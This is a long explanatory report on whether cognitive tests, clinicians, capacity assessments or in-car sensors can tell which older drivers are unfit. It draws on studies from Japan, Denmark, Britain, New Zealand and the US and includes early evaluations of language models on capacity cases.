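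In *Association between mandatory cognitive testing for license renewal and motor vehicle collisions*, Inada, Tomio and colleagues (2023) studied the 2017 change using an *interrupted time series*, a method that checks whether monthly figures depart from their earlier trend after a policy begins. To remove influences that affect all older people, they divided the collision rate in each age group from 75 upwards by the rate among people aged 70 to 74, who were not subject to the policy. If safer cars cut both rates by a tenth, for example, the ratio would stay the same. If the ratio drops, something has changed specifically for people aged 75 and over.

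Between March 2017 and December 2019, drivers aged 75 and over had an estimated 3,670 fewer collisions than expected from the earlier trend (95% confidence interval 2,104 to 5,125). Pedestrians and cyclists in the same age group had an estimated 959 more injuries over that period (24 to 1,834). That is about 108 fewer collisions and 28 more injuries a month. Both changes are small. Drivers aged 70 and over had about 6,700 collisions a month over the whole study.

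By these estimates, the policy prevented almost four collisions for each additional injury. But a collision may hurt several people or leave the older driver unharmed, so, as with Ontario's figures, one number can't be subtracted from the other. The estimate of extra injuries is also very uncertain, as its interval nearly reaches zero. The comparison with people in their early seventies can't remove every other influence either. For example, if news coverage of crashes by very old drivers persuaded people over 75 to give up their licences, the estimates would include the resulting change as an effect of the test.

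The study also measured collisions per head of population rather than per licence or distance driven. Anu Siren, a gerontologist who has studied screening in Denmark, told The Hospitalist that the result therefore does not show that collisions fell because unfit drivers had left the road. Collisions fell only among men. The University of Tsukuba's *Cognitive Screening for Older Drivers Improves Motor Safety* attributes the results to men voluntarily giving up their licences and driving less, but some of those men may have been fit to drive.

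Siren's objection matters for any system that revokes control. Withdrawing licences at random would also reduce collisions, because people who don't drive can't crash as drivers. To show that an assessment works, its designers need evidence that it prevents more crashes per person removed than random selection would. The Japanese study can't provide this evidence because it measures only collisions per head of population.

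### How risk moves when people change transport

People who stop driving still need to get around. They replace some of their old trips with lifts, bus rides, walks or bicycle rides, and give up others. Their risk on the road depends on how many trips of each kind they make and how dangerous each kind is.

Suppose that, for the 82-year-old woman, a trip on foot is three times as dangerous as the same trip by car. If she stops driving, walks a third of her old trips and stays home otherwise, her own risk of injury on the road stays the same, but she loses two thirds of her outings. If she walks half of them, her risk goes up by half. These figures are invented, but it is realistic to assume that walking is more dangerous than going by car. In *Increased traffic injuries among older unprotected road users*, Ichikawa, Inada and Nakahara cite a British study in which people aged 70 and over were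 more likely to die per trip as pedestrians than as drivers or passengers.

Their own data show how many older people in Japan are killed as pedestrians. The table gives annual deaths per 100,000 people from 2005 to 2016. "Drivers" includes people riding motorcycles and mopeds.

| Age | Drivers | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–74 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| 75–79 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 80–84 | 2.7 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
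| 85 and over | 1.5 | 6.2 | 1.5 |

These rates count everyone of a given age, whether or not they drive, so they don't measure the risk per trip. They do show that a policy aimed at older drivers leaves out most of the older people who die on Japan's roads, and could increase those deaths.

Ichikawa and colleagues looked for such an effect after the test began in 2009, using the same kind of comparison between age groups. Among women aged 75 to 84, pedestrian and cycling injuries began to rise relative to those among women aged 70 to 74 as soon as the test was introduced. Women tend to plan to stop driving earlier than men, so a new test may have prompted more of them to stop. For men aged 80 and over, the relative increase was larger but began only in 2012, once every driver covered by the test had taken it, which makes the test a less convincing cause for men. The researchers had earlier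 found no change in collisions among the drivers themselves, and they concluded that the 2009 test had increased deaths and injuries among older people overall.

The study had no data on how far people walked or cycled, so their switch from driving is an inference. It is reasonable because it would explain why injuries rose in the age groups that had to take the test.

A pedestrian rarely kills anyone else, so other road users are safer when an unsafe driver starts walking, even if the former driver is not. But many of the crashes that revoking a licence might prevent would have involved no other road user. *News Coverage of Older Drivers' Fatal Car Crashes* (Ichikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,837 fatal crashes in Japan caused by drivers aged 70 and over between 2016 and 2020. In 37% of them, the car hit an object or hit nothing, and the crash killed the driver or a passenger.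 The share was 17% for drivers aged 30 to 69. For crashes like these, taking away the car replaces a risk to the people in it with whatever risk they face when they travel some other way.

### Denmark, Finland and Sweden

Denmark added a cognitive test to licence renewal for older drivers in 2006. Anu Siren and Annette Meng compared road deaths before and after the change and concluded that the test did not make roads safer (*Cognitive screening of older drivers does not produce safety benefits*, 2012). Deaths among older pedestrians and cyclists rose. Ichikawa and colleagues point out that a simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence about causes, because other things may have changed between the two periods. Denmark is also small enough that the yearly number of deaths can easily change by chance.

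An older comparison of Finland and Sweden found much the same pattern. Finland required drivers to have regular medical examinations from age 70, while Sweden had no age-based check. Liisa Hakamies-Blomqvist and colleagues (1996) found no sign that the Finnish system reduced older drivers' crashes, and more older pedestrians and cyclists died in Finland relative to its population. The two countries also differ in their roads and travel habits, so the examinations may not explain the higher death rate.

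None of these studies is decisive, but they have different weaknesses, and the increase in injuries outside the car appears in Denmark and in both Japanese studies. The benefit to drivers is less consistent, appearing after Japan's 2017 change, when a poor result began to have real consequences, but not after Japan's milder 2009 test or the Danish test. A stricter test may prevent more collisions, but it will also leave more people walking instead of driving.

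### People hide from assessors who can take something away

Screening works only if people agree to be examined. Alice Pomidor, a geriatrician, told Emery that doctors worry that patients they report may become afraid to tell them the truth about other medical conditions. *Computer-Based Driving in Dementia Decision Tool With Mail Support* notes that many doctors avoid discussing driving or reporting patients, partly because they fear damaging the relationship. The fall in return visits in Ontario suggests that this fear is justified.

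In *State Department of Motor Vehicles Reporting Mandates of Dementia Diagnoses and Dementia Underdiagnosis*, Jun and colleagues (2024) tested whether laws requiring clinicians to report dementia to the driver licensing agency affect diagnosis. They used records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, to estimate how many dementia cases each primary care clinician should have diagnosed, given their patients. In the four states with such laws, about 12% of clinicians had diagnosed clearly fewer cases than estimated, compared with about 8% in other states.

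There are only four such states, so some other difference between them and the rest could explain the gap. The study also can't show whether patients kept quiet or doctors avoided asking. But if the laws are the cause, they do harm that crash statistics don't measure, because people without a diagnosis go without treatment, planning and help at home.

Fear of losing a licence is only one reason people don't mention their dementia. Qian and Chen (2025), in *The Undoing of a Diagnosis*, matched Medicare records with a long-running national survey and found that 41% of people with a recorded dementia diagnosis did not report it to the interviewer. Among those who answered for themselves, the figure was 66%, compared with 17% for arthritis. Since answering a research survey doesn't put anyone's licence at risk, they must have had other reasons. Some may have felt ashamed, and others may have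 forgotten the diagnosis or never understood it.

Still, people have a reason to hide from a doctor or a software system that can take something away from them. The car in the example measures the woman's steering directly, so it doesn't depend on her honesty. But once she learns that it can lock her out, she can put tape over the camera, borrow her neighbour's older car or refuse to buy a car with such a system. If she borrows the older car, she loses her own car's automatic braking and lane warnings, and could end up in more danger than if she had been left to drive her own car. The drivers who try hardest to avoid the system may well include some of the least safe, while those who cooperate bear most of the false revocations.

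Tests on volunteers will miss this, because they have nothing to lose and so no reason to hide. A fair test would measure how well the software performs on people who know what they could lose.

### What Illinois and Britain are doing

Illinois used to require drivers aged 79 and over to pass a road test to renew their licence, and was the only US state with such a rule. In July 2026 it raised the age to 87. Drivers aged 79 to 86 must still renew in person and take an eye test, and close relatives can now ask the state to review a driver whose medical or mental condition worries them.

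This moves the state away from screening by age and towards looking into particular people, which fits the weak results of age-based tests abroad. It also matches the American Academy of Neurology's 2010 guidelines, which, according to The Hospitalist, discourage age-based screening and recommend careful evaluation of people with a diagnosed cognitive disorder. But the studies from Japan and Denmark concern short cognitive tests, so they don't show that the road test Illinois gave up was useless. Reports from relatives also have the same drawback as reports from doctors, since a man who knows that his daughter can have him re-examined may stop telling her about his near misses.

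Britain, by contrast, is moving towards compulsory eyesight tests for older drivers. Drivers must renew their licences at 70 and at least every three years after that, but they vouch for their own eyesight. In January 2026, the Department for Transport asked for views on compulsory tests in *Introducing mandatory eyesight testing for older drivers* (2026), without stating a preferred option. In late November, news outlets reported that the government had decided to go ahead. Duff's *Mind the wing mirrors* (2026) puts the number of drivers over 70 at about 6.5 million, which would mean more than two million tests a year. The government had not yet published the final details, according to IBTimes UK's *Association of Optometrists, Drivers Aged Over 70 Support Reported UK Elderly Driver* (2026).

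The professional bodies for optometrists support the plan (College of Optometrists, *College and AOP welcome Government's intention to introduce mandatory sight tests*, 2026), though their members stand to gain work from it. The charity Age UK (2026), which has no such interest, also supports eye tests.

An eye test has a large advantage over a test for dementia. Many people who fail it can get new glasses or have a cataract removed and go back to driving, so they have less to lose and less reason to hide a problem. But Xu and colleagues noted that sharpness of vision by itself is a rather poor predictor of crashes, so the test may prevent few of them. Some people, including some with good eyesight, will probably let their licences lapse rather than take the test, as seems to have happened in Japan. If the government judges the policy only by crashes among older drivers, it will count these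 people as successes. It should also record how many people give up their licences without taking the test, and how many people over 70 are injured while walking or cycling.

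## How do clinicians decide that someone can no longer decide for themselves?

An older driver who fails an eye test or a memory test may still have the capacity to decide to stop driving. If she does, advice might be enough, without anyone locking her car. Doctors have to judge the same kind of capacity when a patient refuses treatment. The most widely used approach comes from the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, who in 1988 listed four abilities that a patient needs in order to make a medical decision: understanding the facts, appreciating that they apply to her, reasoning about the options and expressing a choice.

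### The four abilities in an interview

Doctors test these abilities mainly by asking questions. *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* (Barstow, Shahan and Roberts, 2018) suggests some for each ability. To test understanding, the doctor asks the patient to describe her condition, her options, their risks and benefits, and what will happen if nothing is done. To test appreciation, the doctor asks what she really believes about her condition and what she expects to happen to her if she refuses treatment. To test reasoning, the doctor asks what matters most to her and how she is weighing the pros and cons. To test whether she can express a choice, the doctor asks what she wants to do. Some people can think clearly after a stroke but cannot speak or gesture to express a choice. A patient who keeps reversing her decision may also fail this test.

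The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes an elderly woman with dementia and gangrene in both feet, based on a published case. Her surgeons want to amputate because they believe she may die otherwise. Suppose a doctor asks her Barstow's questions. She explains that the surgeons think her feet are gangrenous and that she could die without the operation, so she understands the facts. She refuses the operation each time the doctor asks, so she can express a choice. But when the doctor asks what will happen if she keeps her feet, she talks about what she will do once they have healed.

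She can report that her surgeons think she is in danger, but she doesn't believe that she is. She therefore fails on appreciation, and the doctor may conclude that she lacks the capacity to refuse. Her reasoning may still be good, since refusing an amputation would make sense if her feet were getting better.

A patient can disbelieve her doctor and still be judged able to decide for herself. A Christian Scientist, for example, may be certain that only prayer will heal her. Clinicians are supposed to distinguish a religious conviction like this from a loss of touch with reality, so they have to find out why the patient disbelieves them.

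Barstow and colleagues give another example, closer to driving. An 88-year-old woman in hospital after a fall can't get out of bed without help, but insists on going home, where she lives alone. They think she probably lacks capacity, because she doesn't realise she will come to harm. But a woman who knew the risk and preferred it to a rehabilitation unit would make the same choice. A doctor could tell the two women apart by asking how each plans to get from her bed to the toilet at night.

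An older driver might accurately repeat her doctor's concerns but still be sure that she drives as well as ever. That alone isn't a failure of appreciation, because many healthy drivers overrate themselves. The doctor would need to see how she responds to evidence about her own driving, such as a dent in her car that she can't explain.

### The rules around the test

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets a legal test based on similar abilities. A person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision.

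The drafters deliberately left out the word "appreciate", according to Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2021) in *Applying decision-making capacity criteria in practice*. The researchers analysed 131 published judgments and found that courts rely on the idea anyway. Appreciation was the most common reason judges and experts gave for their conclusions about capacity, and they sometimes treated it as part of understanding and sometimes as part of using or weighing information.

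The Act presumes that every adult has capacity. An assessor who thinks otherwise has to show that incapacity is more likely than not. The assessor must also judge capacity for a particular decision at a particular time, because someone may be able to choose what to eat but not whether to sell her house. A person who can remember the facts for only a short period may still have capacity, as long as she can retain them while she decides.

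An assessor must take all practicable steps to help someone decide before finding that they lack capacity. Staffordshire County Council's *Mental Capacity Act (MCA) guidance and resources* advises staff to find somewhere quiet and private and to check whether the person uses a hearing aid. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* (2026) suggests avoiding late afternoons and evenings with people who have dementia, because their symptoms can worsen then.

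The Act also protects unwise decisions. A man who accepts that he would be safer in a taxi but prefers to drive may be choosing badly, but that alone doesn't show he lacks capacity. Having capacity doesn't entitle him to drive, because his driving also endangers other people.

### How far assessors agree

If two assessors each found half of their patients incapable by tossing a coin, they would still agree about half of the time. Researchers correct for this with *kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance:

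kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients* (2005), Cairns, Maddock and colleagues had two interviewers separately assess 55 patients in a London psychiatric hospital, up to a week apart. One interviewer found 24 patients incapable and the other found 25. At those rates, they would agree by chance on 51% of patients, finding 20% incapable (0.436 × 0.455) and 31% capable (0.564 × 0.545). They agreed on 91%, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of (0.91 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51), or 0.82.

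Other studies found much less agreement. In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease* (Marson et al., 1997), five experienced physicians watched videotapes of 45 people answering a standard set of questions. The physicians didn't know who had Alzheimer's disease. Their agreement on capacity was 98% for the 16 healthy older people but only 56% for the 29 with mild Alzheimer's.

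| People assessed | Assessors and material | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease (Marson and colleagues) | Five physicians, videotapes | 0.14 |
| 188 people with Alzheimer's disease | Five psychiatrists, 555 videotapes | 0.17 to 0.64 between pairs, 0.40 to 0.45 for the group |
| 40 patients on general medical wards in Britain | Panel of experts, transcripts | 0.76 on average |
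| 55 psychiatric inpatients in London (Cairns and colleagues) | Two interviewers, separate interviews | 0.82 |

Much of the difference probably comes from the patients. A general ward has some people who are clearly capable and others who are clearly not, and assessors agree easily about both. In the study of 40 medical patients, the ones the panel disagreed about had test scores between those of the two clear groups. Mild Alzheimer's disease produces many such borderline cases. The low figures are the better guide for driving, because few people with severe dementia still drive, and the drivers a car flagged would often be borderline.

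Structured tools also seem to help assessors agree. Cairns and colleagues used the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, an interview of about 20 minutes that covers all four abilities, alongside an ordinary clinical interview. But the physicians in Marson's study also watched a standard interview, so asking everyone the same questions doesn't guarantee agreement, and assessors also need to agree on how good the answers have to be.

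The choice of cut-off scores can change many verdicts. In *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, researchers applied two sets of cut-offs to the same group of patients. When the cut-offs were based on normal scores, 31 patients (84%) failed on at least one ability, eight more than the 23 (62%) who failed when the cut-offs were based on experts' judgments.

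Cairns and colleagues asked their raters why they had disagreed. The lenient raters thought that even temporary insight showed some ability to appreciate the illness, while the strict ones treated any significant wavering as a sign of incapacity. More practice at interviewing wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the raters had read the same transcripts and differed over where to set the threshold for capacity.

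High agreement doesn't prove that assessors are right, either. Senior clinicians' average kappa was 0.60 when they judged transcripts alone, and 0.84 when they judged a second set that came with a 200-word summary of each patient's history and risks. The summaries may have helped the clinicians interpret the answers, or they may have given everyone the same first impression. The raters also suspected that they had been more willing to find capacity in patients who accepted treatment.

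No independent measure of capacity exists to settle such doubts. Kupsch, Gather and colleagues reviewed 23 assessment tools in *Assessment of decisional capacity* (2025) and found that developers often checked the tools against experts' opinions or against general cognitive tests that were not designed to measure capacity. An AI system that learned from experts' verdicts would have the same problem, because it could reproduce those verdicts very accurately and still repeat the experts' mistakes.

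### How often doctors miss incapacity

*Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (Sessums et al., 2011) combined results from 43 studies. About 26% of medical inpatients lacked capacity, compared with 2.8% of healthy older people. Doctors recognised only 42% of the patients who lacked it, but they were usually right when they judged that a patient lacked capacity.

Barstow and colleagues note that doctors may fail to recognise incapacity or be reluctant to diagnose it. Laura Sessums told Physician's Weekly that most doctors lack the training, experience and confidence to judge it. The presumption of capacity could also contribute, since it requires doctors who are unsure to leave the decision with the patient.

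The Aid to Capacity Evaluation (ACE) is a free structured interview in which doctors ask about the patient's medical problem, the proposed treatment, the alternatives, the option of refusing, and the likely consequences of accepting or refusing. Doctors also consider whether the patient's decision stems from depression or delusions. Sessums and colleagues judged the ACE the best available tool. A finding of incapacity multiplies the odds that the patient lacks capacity by 8.5, and a finding of capacity multiplies them by 0.21.

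Those multipliers imply that the ACE detects about 81% of people who lack capacity and wrongly flags about 10% of those who have it. The table applies the review's figures to 1,000 medical inpatients, 260 of whom lack capacity.

| Result, per 1,000 inpatients | Doctors' usual judgment | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly found incapable | 110 | 210 |
| Incapable but missed | 150 | 50 |
| Capable but wrongly found incapable | 40 | 70 |

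These are rough estimates, because the figures for the ACE and for doctors' usual judgment come from different studies and have wide margins of error. If they are about right, using the ACE instead of doctors' usual judgment would identify 100 more people who need someone else's help with the decision and wrongly flag 30 more who don't. The balance is much worse among healthy older people, because so few of them lack capacity that about four in five of those flagged would be capable. That is a good reason to use the ACE only when there is already reason to doubt someone's capacity.

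A quick cognitive test is a poor substitute for a capacity assessment. On the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of orientation, memory and similar skills, a score below 20 makes incapacity much more likely and a score above 24 makes it much less likely. Scores from 20 to 24, which are common in mild dementia, barely change the likelihood either way.

### Should doctors drop the concept?

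Some philosophers think better tools would not solve a deeper problem. In *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, Fogal and Schwan imagine two patients, Hansel and Gretel, who each have an infected toe and have identical mental abilities. Both are somewhat paranoid, doubt that they need an amputation, and refuse it. Hansel has other illnesses, so another bout of sepsis would almost certainly kill him, whereas doctors could treat sepsis in Gretel.

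Many clinicians require more ability when a decision is more dangerous, though this practice is disputed. By that standard, Hansel can lack capacity while Gretel has it, even if he governs himself just as well as she does. Fogal and Schwan agree that doctors should overrule Hansel and not Gretel, but they reject the explanation that Hansel lacks capacity. They argue that his doctors are overruling him for his own good and hiding this by calling him incapable. The finding of incapacity can't justify overruling him, because the doctors already took the danger into account when they made it.

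Fogal and Schwan would replace the yes-or-no verdict on capacity with a validated scale of how autonomous a decision is. Doctors would then weigh the result openly against the patient's welfare and values. The patient would always decide above a certain level of autonomy, which most adults could reach. They argue that patients would not lose a safeguard, because doctors could record the same facts about ability and risk without ruling on capacity.

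Fogal and Schwan have not yet built their scale. Kane and colleagues objected to earlier proposals to abandon the concept of capacity because nobody had offered a replacement that could serve all of its ethical, legal and social functions. One function is to establish whether the patient has the final say, and any new system would still need a yes-or-no answer to that question. Assessors who disagree about whether a patient has capacity might also disagree about how much weight her autonomy should carry. But Fogal and Schwan's demand for openness is sound, and doctors can meet it without abandoning the concept, by recording how well a patient reasons separately from how dangerous her choice is.

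### The case for supported decision-making

Disability-rights advocates object to capacity tests for a different reason. Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to provide the support they may need to use it. In 2014, the committee that monitors the treaty concluded that laws discriminate if they remove people's legal power to decide based on a test of their mental abilities.

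The committee wants *supported decision-making* instead. The person chooses someone to help her understand the options, keep track of the facts and communicate her decision, but she decides for herself. The Mental Capacity Act also requires support, but if support fails, it allows somebody else to decide in the person's best interests.

Advocates can point out that most people rely on others for hard decisions, such as an accountant for their taxes, and nobody tests whether they could manage alone. Tests can also mistake a lack of support for a lack of ability. According to *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT-T and MacCAT-CR for monoclonal anti–beta-amyloid antibodies*, the MacArthur treatment interview depends heavily on recalling spoken information, which may put people with dementia at a disadvantage. The version for research consent comes with cards showing the information. A patient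 who forgets what the doctor said might reason well about it with a card to read.

Support has limits, though. A helper could read the surgeons' findings to the woman with gangrene many times and still not persuade her that her feet are in danger. If the helper then decides what she would really want, someone else is making the decision, perhaps with fewer checks than a court would apply. Helpers can also steer people, and a daughter who fears a crash is unlikely to be neutral about her mother's driving. There is still little evidence on how well support works for people with dementia, but *Project DECIDE II*, a randomised trial of supported decisions about future care, should add some.

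The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska offers a way to respect people's wishes even when support fails. She argues that many people with moderate Alzheimer's disease still value things after they have lost the ability to weigh facts, and that others should help them pursue what they value. The 82-year-old woman in the car might be unable to follow an argument about braking distances but still care a great deal about seeing her sister. Whoever decided about the car should then give her another way to visit.

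### What AI systems have done so far

Social services already use AI for supporting tasks in this work. Islington Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026) describes voice-to-text software that helps staff write up assessments. Researchers have begun to test whether AI can also judge if someone is able to decide for themselves.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with specialists on 234 cases that Turkish courts had referred to a hospital. A board of three specialists had assessed each person. The researchers gave each model summaries of the cases and asked it to choose a legal outcome for each, from no guardianship to full guardianship. Agreement between the models and the boards, measured by kappa, ranged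 from 0.60 to 0.73, which is higher than physicians often reach with each other when assessing Alzheimer's patients. When the researchers repeated the test about a month later, each model gave the same answer at least 94% of the time.

The most accurate model matched the board in 86% of cases. But the boards had recommended full guardianship for 66% of the people, so a program that always chose it would have matched them 66% of the time. The models did worst on 27 people for whom the boards recommended a form of guardianship that people request for themselves because of age or illness. They matched the boards in only about 30% of these cases, and mostly chose full guardianship instead. Aydogan and colleagues think the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had.

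The summaries also left out whether the person had asked for guardianship, which partly determined the correct legal answer. Newer models would probably do better on the same material, but they would still lack that fact. Specialists had already done much of the difficult work, since the summaries included findings such as "impaired insight and judgment", which a doctor had reached by talking to the person.

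A German study used material closer to a real interview. The Central Institute of Mental Health's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* reports that ten language models identified symptoms in transcripts of psychiatric interviews about as accurately as a group of mostly young clinicians. But the models only had to recognise symptoms, and a patient with severe symptoms can still be able to make a decision.

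A model can express doubt without being careful. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared models with experts who judged how much support people needed. On a questionnaire about intellectual humility, the models averaged 41 points and the experts 29, but the models' scores were unrelated to how consistent their decisions were.

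*Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity* (MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues, 2023) proposes using AI to screen patients and to alert doctors to their biases. It cites evidence that doctors request capacity assessments disproportionately often for patients from marginalised groups. A model trained on those doctors' records could learn the same pattern.

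### What a car could copy

The woman's car could follow several of these rules without talking to her. Its software could presume she may drive until the evidence shows otherwise, and assess her separately for quiet streets in daylight and for a motorway at night. It could apply the same standard to every driver, which human assessors evidently find difficult. It could also record how well she drives separately from how much harm a mistake might cause, as Fogal and Schwan would want. But to judge her capacity, someone has to ask her what she understands and believes.

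A language model in the car could ask Barstow's questions. It could even show the driver a recording of her drifting out of her lane and ask what she thinks happened, which few doctors can do. Copying how a good assessor responds to confused answers would be harder. A doctor can look for an infection or a new medicine that might explain the confusion, treat the cause and return the next day.

The conversation can also lead patients to change their minds. Many who at first refuse treatment cooperate after a capacity consultation, and MacIntyre and colleagues regard the assessment itself as an intervention. The woman might agree to stop driving after talking it over with a doctor she trusts. She has less reason to be frank with a car that could lock her out. The car could still help by giving her the recordings to take to her doctor.

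## Can clinicians or sensors tell who is unfit to drive?

A doctor who received recordings of the woman's driving would add them to the other parts of an assessment, which usually starts with a history of her illnesses, medicines, crashes and near misses, including whether she has lost her way on a familiar route. Relatives can fill in what a patient leaves out, although some hesitate to. In New Zealand, a change to privacy law in May 2026 means doctors may have to tell a patient when a relative has raised concerns, according to News Wire's *GPs told to drop routine cognitive tests for older drivers* (2026).

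After checking her eyesight, the doctor may give her a short cognitive test. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) takes about ten minutes and tests abilities including orientation, memory, attention and language. In the Trail Making Test, the patient joins 25 dots as fast as she can, first in number order and then alternating between numbers and letters (1, A, 2, B and so on). The alternating part is closer to driving because she has to keep switching her attention without losing her place. In Healthed's *Elderly and fitness to drive*, ageing researcher Kaarin Anstey says that older drivers in Australia crash most often while turning right, across oncoming traffic. She links these crashes to a decline in *executive function*, the ability to plan, switch attention and make complex decisions.

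If the doctor suspects dementia, a clinician can measure its severity with the Clinical Dementia Rating. The clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows her well, then rates her memory, orientation, judgment, community life, home life and personal care. The overall rating is 0 for no dementia, 0.5 for very mild, 1 for mild, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. People with *mild cognitive impairment* (MCI) have measurable problems with memory or thinking but still manage everyday life. They usually score 0.5 too.

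The most direct check is a road test with an instructor or a specially trained occupational therapist. According to Healthed's *Dementia & fitness to drive*, the therapist also takes a detailed history and tests vision, strength, balance and coordination. Family doctors rarely have time for this, so they need to know how much they can learn from an office visit.

### How well office tests predict a road test

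*Cognitive Tests and Determining Fitness to Drive in Dementia* (Bennett, Chekaluk and Batchelor, 2016), a review of studies of drivers with dementia, found no consistent link between individual cognitive tests and driving performance. Combinations of tests that cover several abilities predicted performance better.

People can also score well on a cognitive test and drive badly. In *Cerebral gray matter volume identifies healthy older drivers with a critical decline* (Putra, Park and Yamashita, 2025), 94 healthy Japanese drivers, aged 78 on average, drove around a closed course. An instructor rated how they looked around, chose their speed, signalled, steered, positioned the car and kept it stable. The 14 worst drivers averaged 28.4 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, and the other 80 averaged 28.3. The researchers had excluded anyone with dementia and every participant scored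 at least 24, so the scores had little room to differ. Doctors who screen healthy people at licence renewal face the same difficulty.

A diagnosis may not help much either. *Sensor-Detected Differences in Behaviors of Older Drivers with Pre-MCI* (Tappen, Newman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of American veterans whose clinicians had referred them for a road test. Eighteen percent failed, and failure was unrelated to age or diagnosis.

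Clinicians' overall opinions of patients' fitness to drive are moderately accurate. *Clinician Assessment of the Driving Competence of Patients with Dementia* (Ott et al., 2005) compared clinicians' opinions with a driving instructor's ratings. Individual clinicians' accuracy ranged from 62% to 78%. The most accurate clinicians had special training in assessing dementia but were not always the most experienced. As with judgments of capacity, a patient's result may depend on which doctor she sees.

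### Many people with mild dementia still pass

The American Academy of Neurology's 2010 guideline cites evidence that as many as 76% of people with mild dementia can pass a road test. A column in the Northern Advocate, a New Zealand newspaper, describes a 2020 study of 34 drivers diagnosed with dementia. Six failed, and 19 kept full driving privileges. Goodfellow Unit, which educates New Zealand doctors, advises them to treat a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment or dementia as a reason to assess someone's driving, but not necessarily as a reason to stop it.

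Someone who passes a road test may not stay fit to drive for long. *A Longitudinal Study of Drivers with Alzheimer Disease* (Ott et al., 2008) followed 84 people with early Alzheimer's disease and 44 healthy people of similar age for up to three years, repeating the road test. Most of those with Alzheimer's passed at the start. Both groups' driving then got worse, but it declined faster in the group with Alzheimer's. Participants who had more severe dementia, were older, or had less education were more likely to fail or get a marginal result. Some people with very mild dementia went on driving safely for a long time.

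A doctor therefore has to reassess these patients regularly, because one test can't show how fast someone is declining. This need for repeated assessment is the best argument for a car that records every trip.

Pass rates also leave out people who have already given up driving. Tappen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which 49 of the 50 people diagnosed with dementia stopped driving afterwards. Those who still drive and agree to a test may be unusually able or unusually determined.

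The road test also has weaknesses. One examiner usually rates one drive, sometimes in an unfamiliar car, so nerves could make a safe driver fail. If the examiner gives directions, the test may also miss someone who handles the car well but gets lost when alone. Even an office test that predicted road-test results perfectly would repeat these mistakes.

### New Zealand's advice to stop routine screening

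New Zealanders must renew their driving licences at 75, at 80 and every two years after that, each time with a medical certificate. The transport agency, NZTA, said in 2024 that it left cognitive tests to doctors' discretion, but the public broadcaster RNZ (2024) reported that their use was widespread. On 15 September 2026, the Royal New Zealand College of General Practitioners advised doctors to stop giving these tests routinely.

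The change follows a review that NZTA and the government's Office for Seniors commissioned from Ngaire Kerse and Ruth Teh of the University of Auckland. They concluded that current evidence does not support routine cognitive testing of older drivers who are physically and mentally healthy. They found that common tests such as the MoCA and the Mini-ACE, another short screening test, indicate overall thinking ability but do not accurately predict how well someone drives.

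Older drivers had more crashes per kilometre in NZTA's records for 2020 to 2022. Kerse and Teh urged caution in interpreting this and wrote that ageing alone does not cause crashes, but they did not conclude that older drivers are as safe as younger ones. They also noted that dementia affects about 4% of people aged 60 and over and about 14% of those aged 80 and over.

Under the new guidance, doctors can still test a patient's cognition if they have a clinical reason, such as concern about memory, or don't know the patient well enough to judge. News Wire reports that the College recommends the Mini-ACE for most patients, with alternatives for Māori patients aged 55 and over and for people with limited English or literacy. If the result suggests impairment, the College considers the Trail Making Test a better indicator of driving performance.

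A doctor who is still unsure can send the patient for a short, free on-road test or to an occupational therapist, though cost and location limit access to therapists. The College's one firm rule is that people with moderate or severe dementia are not medically fit to drive.

The New Zealand Government's *New GP guidance supports fairer assessments for older drivers* (2026) describes screening for cognitive impairment and assessing driving as separate tasks. That distinction is sound, but the tests still have some use. A low score is stronger evidence when a daughter reports that the patient has got lost twice this month. Doctors who rely on their own judgment will also miss some impaired drivers whom a routine test would have caught. The guidance changed too recently for crash figures to show how many.

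Australia is reviewing its fitness-to-drive standards. It had 795,619 drivers aged 80 and over in 2025, up from 460,273 a decade earlier (Wisbey, 2026, *National review reignites fitness-to-drive assessment debate*). The Australian Medical Association supports research into tools that could make doctors' assessments more consistent, but it opposes replacing clinical judgment with technology, according to its Western Australian branch, AMA (WA).

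### Why an accurate test can still flag mostly fit drivers

Suppose 50 of 1,000 drivers are unfit, and a test gives the right answer for 90% of the unfit drivers and 90% of the fit ones. Most real tests are less accurate than this.

| | Unfit | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as unfit | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Cleared | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A flagged driver has a 32% chance (45 in 140) of being unfit. As with capacity tests on healthy older people, most flags are wrong because fit drivers far outnumber unfit ones. A car that locked out everyone it flagged would wrongly stop 95 fit drivers and still let five unfit ones drive.

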